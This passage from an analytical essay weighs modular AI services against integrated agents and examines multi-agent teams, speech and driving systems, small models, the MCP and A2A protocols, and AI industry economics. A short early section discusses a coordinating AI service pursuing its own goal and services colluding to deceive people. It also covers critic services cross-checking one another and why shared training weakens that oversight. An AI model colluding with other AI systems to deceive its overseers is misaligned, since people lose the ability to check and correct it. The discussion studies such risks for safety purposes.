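Drexler had already granted much of this. He wrote that services would make AGI agents easier to build, and that people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it. He expected services to come first because they could grow out of ordinary software development, while AGI agents seemed to require conceptual breakthroughs. In his later review, he wrote that language models had made general agents look easier to achieve, and that people seemed likely to develop them. This concession weakens the argument that agents will be delayed, but it leaves open whether buyers will prefer them, and for which work.

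Agents could also emerge gradually as companies remove people from the process. Ngo argued that when a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The combined system might then receive a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But Drexler's own report had given reasons to expect people to stay in charge of strategy. An AI able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, strategic choices seldom have to be made instantly, and leaders will want to keep their authority. This is plausible for a company's few biggest decisions, but less so for an insurer's thousands of small ones, where a person's approval may cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

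### Generality inside one service

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, criticized plans that rely on people working with narrow AI services. He expected that either the services would lack the essential part of intelligence, and so be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend. Even behind an interface, an AI that behaves well in training may stop doing so in unfamiliar situations.

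Such generality is most likely to appear in the service that coordinates the others. Ngo pointed out that a coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for a long time. It could use the narrow services to pursue a goal of its own.

Drexler argued that even powerful services can check one another if developers give them different knowledge and roles, make them compete to find flaws, and prevent them from remembering earlier encounters. The services would then find it difficult to cooperate in deceiving people.

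How well this works depends on whether the critics fail independently. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of dangerous plans. All three would miss the same plan only 0.1% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but could do so 10% of the time if they ran on the same network and had the same blind spots. Drexler thought that developers could make copies of a language model differ through further training and instructions, but the copies would probably still share some weaknesses. Running the services on one network could therefore undermine this safety measure even if the services looked separate.

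### How large are the indivisible tasks?

Hanson thought much of this dispute was about efficiency. He called a set of tasks a "lump" if splitting it among several services would make it much less efficient. If the lumps are small, Drexler's model should be competitive. If some are very large, the most productive systems may also be the hardest to control.

Hanson compared the question with the old prediction by Marx, Engels and others that a few giant firms would come to run the whole economy. Most scholars no longer expect this, because firms benefit from making something in-house mainly when the work needs close coordination with their central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Hanson saw the fear of huge unified AI systems as a similar mistake. He added that even the best machine-learning systems have considerable internal structure, and that broader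 systems would need more.

The comparison with firms is useful because firms make things themselves for reasons that resemble Christensen's reasons for integrated design. But the size of firms is weak evidence about the size of tasks, since a small firm can sell a very general agent and a large one can sell thousands of narrow services. A more direct test would be to give a whole task to one AI system, then divide the same task between two copies, with the first passing the second only a page of notes. If the result is nearly as good, the task can be divided at that point.

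### Where the analogy may fail

Christensen's prediction holds only if buyers stop paying for better performance beyond some level. Some AI work clearly has such a level, since a restaurant has little use for a better translation of its menu once it has an accurate one. In a contest, though, the level a buyer needs depends on the opponent. A bank defending its network against AI-assisted attackers needs better defences whenever the attackers improve. If its needs rise as fast as the technology, performance never exceeds them, and an integrated design could keep its advantage indefinitely.

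Demand for AI can also grow without buyers needing higher quality. Drexler observed that better models tend to increase demand, with more copies running at once. A restaurant chain that begins translating its menus into 50 languages buys more translations, but each can be as simple as before. AI can therefore overshoot what buyers need in particular kinds of work even if total demand for AI has no limit.

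Natural language may also let services work together earlier than the theory predicts. Designers of a conventional interface have to define in advance what each side will send. Two AI systems that communicate in ordinary language can describe an unusual case or ask about an unclear instruction, so designers give up less when they divide the work. People can also inspect a written message more easily than the long lists of numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network.

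But language mainly helps with specifying an interface. It helps less with verification, because two systems can use the same words and understand them differently, and it helps little with dependencies that nobody has noticed. The ceramics company that Christensen helped to found could have asked the carmaker anything about the piston pins, and the carmaker still would not have known how much of the engine depended on their weight.

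AI could also make it cheaper to redesign a whole system, which would weaken one of the main reasons for using modules. In the earlier example based on Baldwin and Clark's model, a firm with 25 modules gained five times as much as an integrated firm that spent the same on redesigns. That advantage would almost disappear if AI cut the cost of redesigning the whole to a twenty-fifth but didn't change the cost of redesigning a module. If AI made both 25 times cheaper, the modular firm would again gain five times as much. Cheaper redesign therefore favours unified systems only if the cost of changing the whole falls proportionally more than the cost of changing the parts. That is more likely for ordinary software, which an AI can rewrite quickly, than for a large network that developers would have to retrain at great expense.

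## One model or many parts: comparisons of AI systems that do the same work

Drexler, Shah and Ngo argued mostly about systems that did not exist yet. Engineers have since built both integrated and modular systems that hold conversations, drive cars, write software and prove theorems. Comparisons between them rarely isolate the effect of the design. A team of agents usually uses more computing power than a single agent, and a newer system often contains a better model, so either could explain a higher score. The most informative studies keep the model and the computing power fixed and change only how the work is divided.

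### Why chains fail, and what a check changes

If a job has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Now suppose that a check after each step catches 80% of errors, and the system retries the step once when it catches one. The probability that a step succeeds on the first attempt is 0.95, and the probability that it fails, the check catches the error and the retry succeeds is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.038. Each step therefore succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole ten-step job succeeds about 89% of the time (0.988¹⁰).

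| Check | Job succeeds | Average number of repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| Once, at the end, catching 80% of failed jobs | 79% | 3.2 |
| After every step, catching 80% of errors | 89% | 0.4 |
| After every step, catching 20% of errors | 66% | 0.1 |

Checking between steps works better than checking at the end and wastes less work, because the system repeats one step instead of all ten. The last row shows the results if the checker misses most of the errors the worker misses.

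The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that works through ten steps. Separate parts do worse only if the handovers add errors, as in the insurance example. But each handover also produces output that a person or another program can check.

### Speech: one model or a chain of three

A voice assistant can be a chain of three parts: a recognizer turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesizer reads it aloud. It can also be a single speech-to-speech model that takes in sound and produces sound.

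When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that the model could reply to speech in about 0.3 seconds, while its earlier chain of separate models took an average of 2.8 seconds with one language model and 5.4 seconds with a better one. The speech recognizer in that chain passed on only the words, so the language model received no information about the speaker's tone of voice or any background noise.

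Chains have since become faster because developers overlap the steps. In an invented example, the recognizer finishes 0.3 seconds after the caller stops talking. The language model takes 2 seconds to write a full reply but only 0.4 to write its first sentence, and the synthesizer takes 0.2 seconds to start speaking. If each part waits for the previous one to finish, the caller waits 2.5 seconds. If the synthesizer starts on the first sentence while the model writes the rest, the caller waits 0.9 seconds.

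At first, the chain was much more accurate. On Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions released in December 2024, GPT-4o got 92% right in text and 66% in speech. A chain built around the same model scored almost as well as the model did in text. OpenAI's main speech-to-speech model reached 83% in August 2025, and the best models from other companies passed 90% by the end of that year. The composed system led on accuracy first and the integrated one caught up later, which is the order Shah expected and the reverse of Christensen's.

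Chains are still easier to inspect. The transcript is exactly what the language model received, so a bank can store it, delete card numbers from it, and check whether a mistake came from the transcription or from the language model's reasoning. OpenAI also offers transcripts of what callers say to its speech-to-speech models, but a separate recognizer produces them, so they may differ from how the main model interpreted the audio. A hospital with a chain can also switch to a recognizer that handles drug names without changing the rest of the system.

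### Driving: training the parts together

Self-driving software traditionally has separate modules. Perception finds other road users, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. The perception module might pass on a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist". If the list has no field for whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, the planner cannot take that into account.

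End-to-end training removes this restriction. Developers run the whole system, measure the error in its final output, and calculate how much each adjustable number in every part contributed to that error. They then change all the numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeat, often millions of times. The perception part learns to pass on whatever information improves the driving, usually as long lists of unlabeled numbers. When developers instead train perception separately, a badly placed box around a distant parked car may count as much as one around a cyclist just ahead.

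UniAD, a 2023 research system for self-driving cars, had separate parts for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but its developers trained them together. Its planned paths differed from those of human drivers by an average of 1.03 metres, compared with 2.11 metres for an earlier camera-based system. But the test replayed recorded drives, so the system's choices did not affect what happened next. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) showed that a simple network could do about as well using little more than the car's own speed and recent movement. In a 2023 competition where planners' choices did affect the simulated drive, the winning planner relied mainly on hand-written rules.

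Companies have moved towards end-to-end training anyway. Tesla said that version 12 of its driving software, released to customers in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with a single network for city streets. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a mixed design in December 2025. Its modules exchange learned lists of numbers, so engineers can train them together. They also produce readable descriptions of objects and roads, which other software uses to check the planned path. Nvidia's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional set of modules as a safety check.

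No road test shows how much of any company's safety record comes from its architecture. Tesla and Waymo also differ in their sensors, their maps and where their cars drive. The mixed designs show that engineers can train the parts together and still keep a readable interface between them where safety requires one.

### A single agent or a team

In June 2025, two companies published nearly opposite advice about AI agents within a day of each other. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing work among several agents in "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Anthropic explained why its research tool used several agents.

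The two principles in Cognition's post, quoted in *Context Engineering* (2025), are that agents should share the full record of their work and that "actions carry implicit decisions", which can conflict. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, gave an example in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). If one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another draws the bird, the first might produce scenery that looks like Super Mario and the second a bird from some other game. Each agent would have followed its instructions without knowing what style the other had chosen. Yan accepted helper agents that only read code and report back, because they make few decisions that could conflict.

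Anthropic's research tool has a lead agent that plans the work and sends several helpers to search at the same time. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The helpers could divide up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

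The team also used far more computing power, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic itself advised against teams for work with many dependencies between agents, which it said included most coding, so the two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggested.

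*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams of agents, giving both equal budgets and the same tools and instructions. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams took four forms. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both.

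| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Overall, teams did 0.3% worse on average. With equal budgets, the best team gained only 9% on web research. This strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic's much larger gain came partly from extra tokens, although the models and questions differed.

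Financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same on the researchers' scale of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), yet teams of agents greatly improved results in financial analysis and seriously worsened them in Minecraft. A financial analyst can study regulation, company filings and operations separately and combine the findings at the end. Making a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, then placing the stone, then crafting the wall. The teams had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though any agent could see both at once, and they used their budget on messages. This supports explanations based on how far a task can be divided, such as Simon's idea of near decomposability, more than Christensen's emphasis on whether performance is good enough.

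Kim and colleagues also proposed that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This resembles the reverse of Christensen's prediction, because composed systems would lose their advantage as performance improved. The rule is approximate, since one type of team did better than a single agent that already scored 62.9% on office tasks. Their full statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the set-ups held back for testing but explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

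The study reported that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times when agents worked without checking each other, and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. These numbers estimate how much extra work failed coordination caused. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The comparison still supports checking between steps.

### Whether newer models work better in teams

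Better models could make teams of agents more useful by improving each member, or less useful by leaving less for a team to add. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. Five of the teams scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points lower than the single agent and cost more for the accuracy they delivered. The sixth team's result was too close to the single agent's to tell which was better.

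Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested much newer models on building 50 web applications. Each application needed a database, an interface and other parts that must work together. Automated testers clicked through the finished product. A lead agent could use up to five helpers at once. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
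| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than Sol's best team for less than half the price, so a buyer might do better to switch models than to add agents. Most of the extra cost came from helpers rereading the specification and their own notes at every step.

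The two models also organized their teams differently. Sol's lead agent handed out the work within minutes. Opus's lead usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, much as IBM's engineers wrote the rules for System/360, and then sent out builders and testers in turn. Opus scored higher, but it also did so without a team, so the results do not show that writing the rules first helped. Vals AI ran each set-up only once.

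Cognition changed its position within ten months. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes Cognition's new view that teams of agents work if only one agent at a time writes code and the others contribute advice. Devin now writes a change, and a second agent reviews it without seeing Devin's instructions or notes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, 58% of them severe.

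This arrangement breaks Cognition's earlier rule about sharing everything. The company says that models reason less well when they have a lot to read, and that a reviewing model that starts fresh is more likely to flag a mistake in the original instructions. So even copies of one model can catch each other's errors if they are given different information, though the figures do not show how many bugs both copies missed.

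Teams can also help when every member works on the whole problem. In Baldwin and Clark's option model, a firm makes several independent attempts and keeps the best. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, instead let AI agents read each other's results while they were still working. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of communicating agents solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. In another test, four agents tried to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with high accuracy. Their best program was 3,160 bytes when they worked separately and 1,957 bytes when they communicated, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human solution. Independent attempts could still do better when computing power was limited or when agents had no clear measure of progress.

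### A thousand copies of one model

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. One agent led, 999 helped, and they shared their work through a database. They finished in 28.7 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, one agent at the same pace would have needed more than three years.

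The task suited a team unusually well because it met all three of Christensen's conditions for a workable interface. Each statement specified exactly what an agent had to prove, and a program called Lean verified the proof. Other agents could then rely on the result without knowing its proof, so there were few hidden dependencies. Even so, agents in an earlier version of the project lost track of each other's work until Anthropic moved them to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which.

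That earlier version took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The new team used roughly 2 billion output tokens, about a third as many, which would cost about $80,000 at the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the larger team, because that team also had a better model and 47 smaller results that the first project had proved, and Anthropic did not report an attempt by a single agent for comparison.

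All 1,000 agents ran on the same trained network, so the team was modular in its task but not in its training. The lead could give any statement to any helper, but the team had no separate algebra part that Anthropic could replace to improve its algebra. Anthropic would have to train the whole model further, which could change its other abilities. Such a team lacks most of the value that Baldwin and Clark found in modules, which is the freedom to improve one and leave the others alone.

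The copies' shared weaknesses mattered little for the proof, because Lean rejects a false step no matter how many agents accept it, but they would matter more for a legal opinion or a business plan. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as equals with their own goals.

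No single team size is best for every task. For building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the added coordination outweighed the savings. Eight is far fewer than 1,000 agents, although token use measures efficiency, not the quality of the result.

The way a team of agents coordinates can matter as much as its size. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared an old and a new way of organizing agents at the coding company Cursor, using the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation. With the model Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while Cursor had to stop the old one before its second hour. One recurring problem was that two planning agents,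 unaware of each other, designed the same feature in different ways. Yan had warned about this kind of conflict.

### Small specialist models

A team can also be modular in training if its members run on different models. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argued that agents send large general models many simple requests that small models could handle. They proposed recording an agent's requests, grouping similar ones, and training a small model for each group. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) likewise recommended using small models for most steps and a large one for the hardest cases.

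This is close to Drexler's original picture of specialized services, and to Christensen's prediction for work that general models already do better than needed. But Belcak and colleagues gave only an argument and a plan, and later tests have had mixed results.

The best support for specialized models comes from narrow tasks. Cognition trained a model called SWE-check only to find bugs. On the company's internal tests, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a leading general model, and ran about ten times faster. ZenML also describes Cosine, a company that trained smaller models for separate coordinating and coding roles, for customers who could not use the largest models. Cosine reported a 31% improvement on a software benchmark with 60% less hardware.

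Putting a small model in charge is harder. Cognition had its fast model SWE-1.5 do the main work and call a stronger one when necessary. SWE-1.5 was "not good enough" because it often failed to identify when it needed help or what to request. Its successor did better but still fell short of what the company wanted. Pairing two leading models from different companies worked well because each was better at some tasks, but most of the savings were lost.

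Cursor reversed the roles, with a strong model as planner and cheap ones as workers. Every mix of models in the SQLite experiment produced similar quality. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the experiment cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's Composer 2.5 doing the work, $1,928 with Grok 4.5 in every role, and $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in every role. Most of the saving therefore came from avoiding an expensive model for the routine work, and a buyer could get much of it without mixing models. Cursor sells Composer, so it has an interest in the result.

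By contrast, *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), a test by the software developer AkitaOnRails, found that no combination of a strong planner and a cheap worker beat Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, which scored 97 out of 100 in 18 minutes for about $4. Adding a cheaper worker to GPT-5.4 cut the cost from about $16 to between $1 and $3 but lowered the score by three points. A job that takes one agent 18 minutes may be too small to justify the extra work of handing it over, while rebuilding a database involves hours of routine work.

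General models are also getting smaller. According to the research institute imec, Qwen3.8-27B fits on one high-end graphics chip and outscores models several times its size on a broad index of ability. If small models can do many kinds of work well, a firm can save money without training a specialist for each task.

### Models trained with the software that runs them

An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model tools, selects its input and runs its commands. A developer can usually connect a different model by changing a few lines of code, but the new model may perform worse if the old one was trained in that harness.

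Joint training can bring large gains. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to divide work among helpers and run them in parallel. *Agent swarm*, by the vendor Doubleword, cites Moonshot's report that this raised the model's score on a web-browsing test by 17.8 points over a single agent and cut the delay by a factor of 4.5. Doubleword adds that the method also works with other models, though the training helps.

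A harness built closely around one model can also save money. Providers store the results of text a model has already processed, so continuing from the same text is much cheaper. *Aftermarket harnesses* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, can reuse about 96% of such text and saves 90% on helpers that start from nearly identical text. Another model cannot use these stored results. If reused text costs a tenth as much as new text, switching models in the middle of a long job makes the next reading of everything so far cost ten times as much as it would have with the original model.

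The same article gives two examples of models that scored higher outside their developer's own harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in Cursor's harness than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 nearly doubled its score for working code in one test when it ran outside OpenAI's Codex. These results show that a company that makes both the model and the harness does not always combine them best. However, two examples cannot settle whether developers' own harnesses generally work better, and the article is an investor's case for independent harnesses.

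Even a new version of the same model can disrupt a working system. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model behaves differently from its predecessors, and it includes advice on instructions written for earlier models, on when the model stops work and on how it uses helpers. The specification for connecting to the model covers how to send text and receive a reply, but not these behaviors. By Christensen's conditions, the interface between model and harness is only partly specified, so a developer who changes the model has to test the whole agent again.

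## The AI industry: what buyers pay for, shared standards and who integrates

Christensen's theory depends on whether buyers will pay for one AI system's better performance over another's, which benchmarks don't measure. The AI industry is a useful test of the theory because its outcome is still unknown, so nobody can select evidence to fit the outcome.

### When a cheaper model is good enough

Suppose a company can use either of two hypothetical models to answer customers' questions. The strong one costs 10 cents per question and gets 1% of answers wrong. The cheap one costs 1 cent and gets 4% wrong. Over 100 questions, the strong model costs $9 more and avoids three mistakes on average, so it is worth buying only if a mistake costs the company more than $3.

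| Cost of one mistake | Strong model, total cost per question | Cheap model, total cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 11 cents | 5 cents |
| $3 | 13 cents | 13 cents |
| $10 | 20 cents | 41 cents |

If both models become ten times more reliable and prices stay the same, the dividing line rises from $3 to $30. The cheap model takes over more of the work, even though it still makes four times as many mistakes as the strong one. Overshoot in AI can therefore happen while buyers still care about mistakes, as long as avoiding the remaining ones costs more than it saves.

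### Easy questions and hard jobs

Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They wrote the questions in sets of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. The five most reliable models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers estimated that if these five answered each question in a set four times, they would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time on average.

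GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole sets. If its mistakes had been random, it would have passed only about 70% of the sets (0.978¹⁶), so it must have kept failing the same questions. A buyer can find those questions by testing and give them to a person. But a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, so a company that has tested a model on one request still doesn't know how it will handle a similar one. This falls short of Christensen's condition that an interface be predictable.

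The results also depended on the kind of question. Among the top nine models, scores on whole sets ranged from 83% to 98% for mathematics and symbols, and from 62% to 90% for pictures. Small, fast models did much worse. GPT-6 Luna was right 74.8% of the time on single tries but passed only 25.6% of the sets.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People make mistakes too. Volunteers or staff working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed the questions people found hardest.

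AI agents are much further from being good enough at long research jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

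OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use these agents more and more. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of agent computing a day. In October the figure was $2,400. These are list prices, which OpenAI does not have to pay, so they measure use better than willingness to pay. They do suggest that people with hard enough work will keep buying more AI long before it is reliable.

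### Who uses the cheap models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. In November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation found that companies choose these models because they are inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

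Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

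Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model once and run it millions of times. The chairmen were also making a case for barring Chinese models from federal contract work, as Prokerala reports, and the three companies they examined were examples rather than a representative sample. Still, Airbnb's own figures show that a large company trusts a cheap model with a lot of routine work.

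This looks like what Christensen expected from customers with modest needs, but it is evidence of overshoot only if Airbnb gave up some performance to save money. If Qwen summarizes calls as well as a more expensive model, Airbnb found a better deal, much as some PC buyers may have done with AMD's chips in the 1990s. The deal may be temporary. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

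Open weights can also help a company integrate. Airbnb can alter Qwen to suit its customer service, whereas a company that rents a closed model has to fit its application around the model. Christensen saw the same difference between Linux and Windows. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot, so it controls both the model and the software around it without having had to train a model from scratch.

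Data on which models people use for which tasks are scarce. OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach many models through one connection, published some in late 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open-weight models handled about a third of the service's text, and more than half of that third was role-play. Anthropic's relatively expensive models received over 60% of the spending on programming for most of the period. As the theory predicts, programmers who need working code paid for strong models, while people writing stories with an AI often chose cheap ones. However, some people may choose open models for role-play because closed ones refuse certain content. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they signed up for a service that makes it easy to switch models.

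### What the shared protocols settle

Suppose there are five AI assistants and 40 programs they might use, such as calendars and databases. If developers write a separate connector for every pair, they need 200. If everyone follows one standard, each assistant and each program needs only one connector, for a total of 45.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard of this kind. A program sends the assistant a list of its tools, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, then the program runs the tool and returns the result. Another standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent give a task to a second agent without seeing the second agent's tools or memory.

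| Protocol | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | How a program lists its tools, and the format of requests and results | Whether a tool's description is accurate, and when a model should use the tool |
| A2A | How an agent advertises its skills, accepts a task, reports progress and returns the result | Whether the agent is competent, what it has assumed, and who pays for its mistakes |

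For example, a hotel could use MCP to offer a tool that cancels bookings. The standard lets any assistant send the booking number in the right form. But when a guest writes "I might not make it on Friday", one model may ask what the guest wants and another may cancel the room. As with a harness, the hotel can connect a new model easily but has to test how it behaves.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. As a result, no single company can easily charge for either standard, as Windley expected of the earlier standard SOAP.

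The timing fits Christensen's theory less well, because MCP spread while agents were still failing at most long jobs. Baldwin and Clark's theory explains the timing more easily, since being able to combine many tools is valuable even when the agent using them is mediocre. Christensen could reply that companies choose an architecture separately at each interface. The connection to a calendar barely limits an agent's performance, so developers lose little by standardizing it. The connection between a model and its harness affects performance much more, and developers still often design those two together.

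### How easily buyers switch

DoorDash told the House investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace. So a single company can treat some models as interchangeable parts and depend heavily on another.

Contracts do little to hold customers. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But few companies seem to switch. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of companies had changed their model supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Companies may have stayed because switching was troublesome, or because their supplier kept improving.

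A company can also divide its work by routing easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. This saves money only if the system can identify hard requests in advance. Cognition found that its small model often could not. Kelly and colleagues found variation between near-identical questions, which suggests that the problem is general.

### Who is integrating

Cursor began as a code editor that used other companies' models, at first mainly to complete the next few lines of a program. As customers began to give it whole jobs, the company started training its own models. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX chose to buy, and Moon's *SpaceX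 has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026) reported in August that the purchase was complete.

This sequence fits Christensen's prediction that integration returns when buyers' needs jump. An editor could hand the small job of completing a line of code to almost any good model, but a job lasting hours depends on how well the model and the editor work together. Cursor (2026), however, emphasized a different benefit: access to SpaceX's computing power, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Merging to secure a scarce input is closer to the Nigerian noodle maker's reason for integrating than to a mainframe designer's. Cursor also had a commercial reason to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, since both sold competing coding tools.

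Model developers have moved towards the customer as well. In 2025, OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT that could browse websites and fill in forms for its user. More recently it combined its coding agent with its general assistant or, as Thompson put it, "refashioned Codex as the new ChatGPT". Developers and cloud companies have also moved into chip design. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on processors it designs, Amazon and Microsoft have their own AI chips, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to develop one with the chip company Broadcom.

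Anthropic shows that a leading developer doesn't have to own its computers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital in the first half of 2026. It has signed contracts worth $630 billion for computing, with suppliers that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic in models and coding tools. Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips for data centres that other companies operate, so it too is becoming somewhat more integrated.

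Nvidia is expanding in the other direction. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share and download open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Owning the site may bring Nvidia closer to the people who choose chips, but it does not make chips and models more interdependent.

### Where the profit falls

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Anthropic's share listing documents describe a model developer's finances in unusual detail. The most comparable figures here for a cloud company are Amazon's, but they are a year older, and Amazon's cloud division also does a lot of business unrelated to AI.

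| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion (net income) | 56% |
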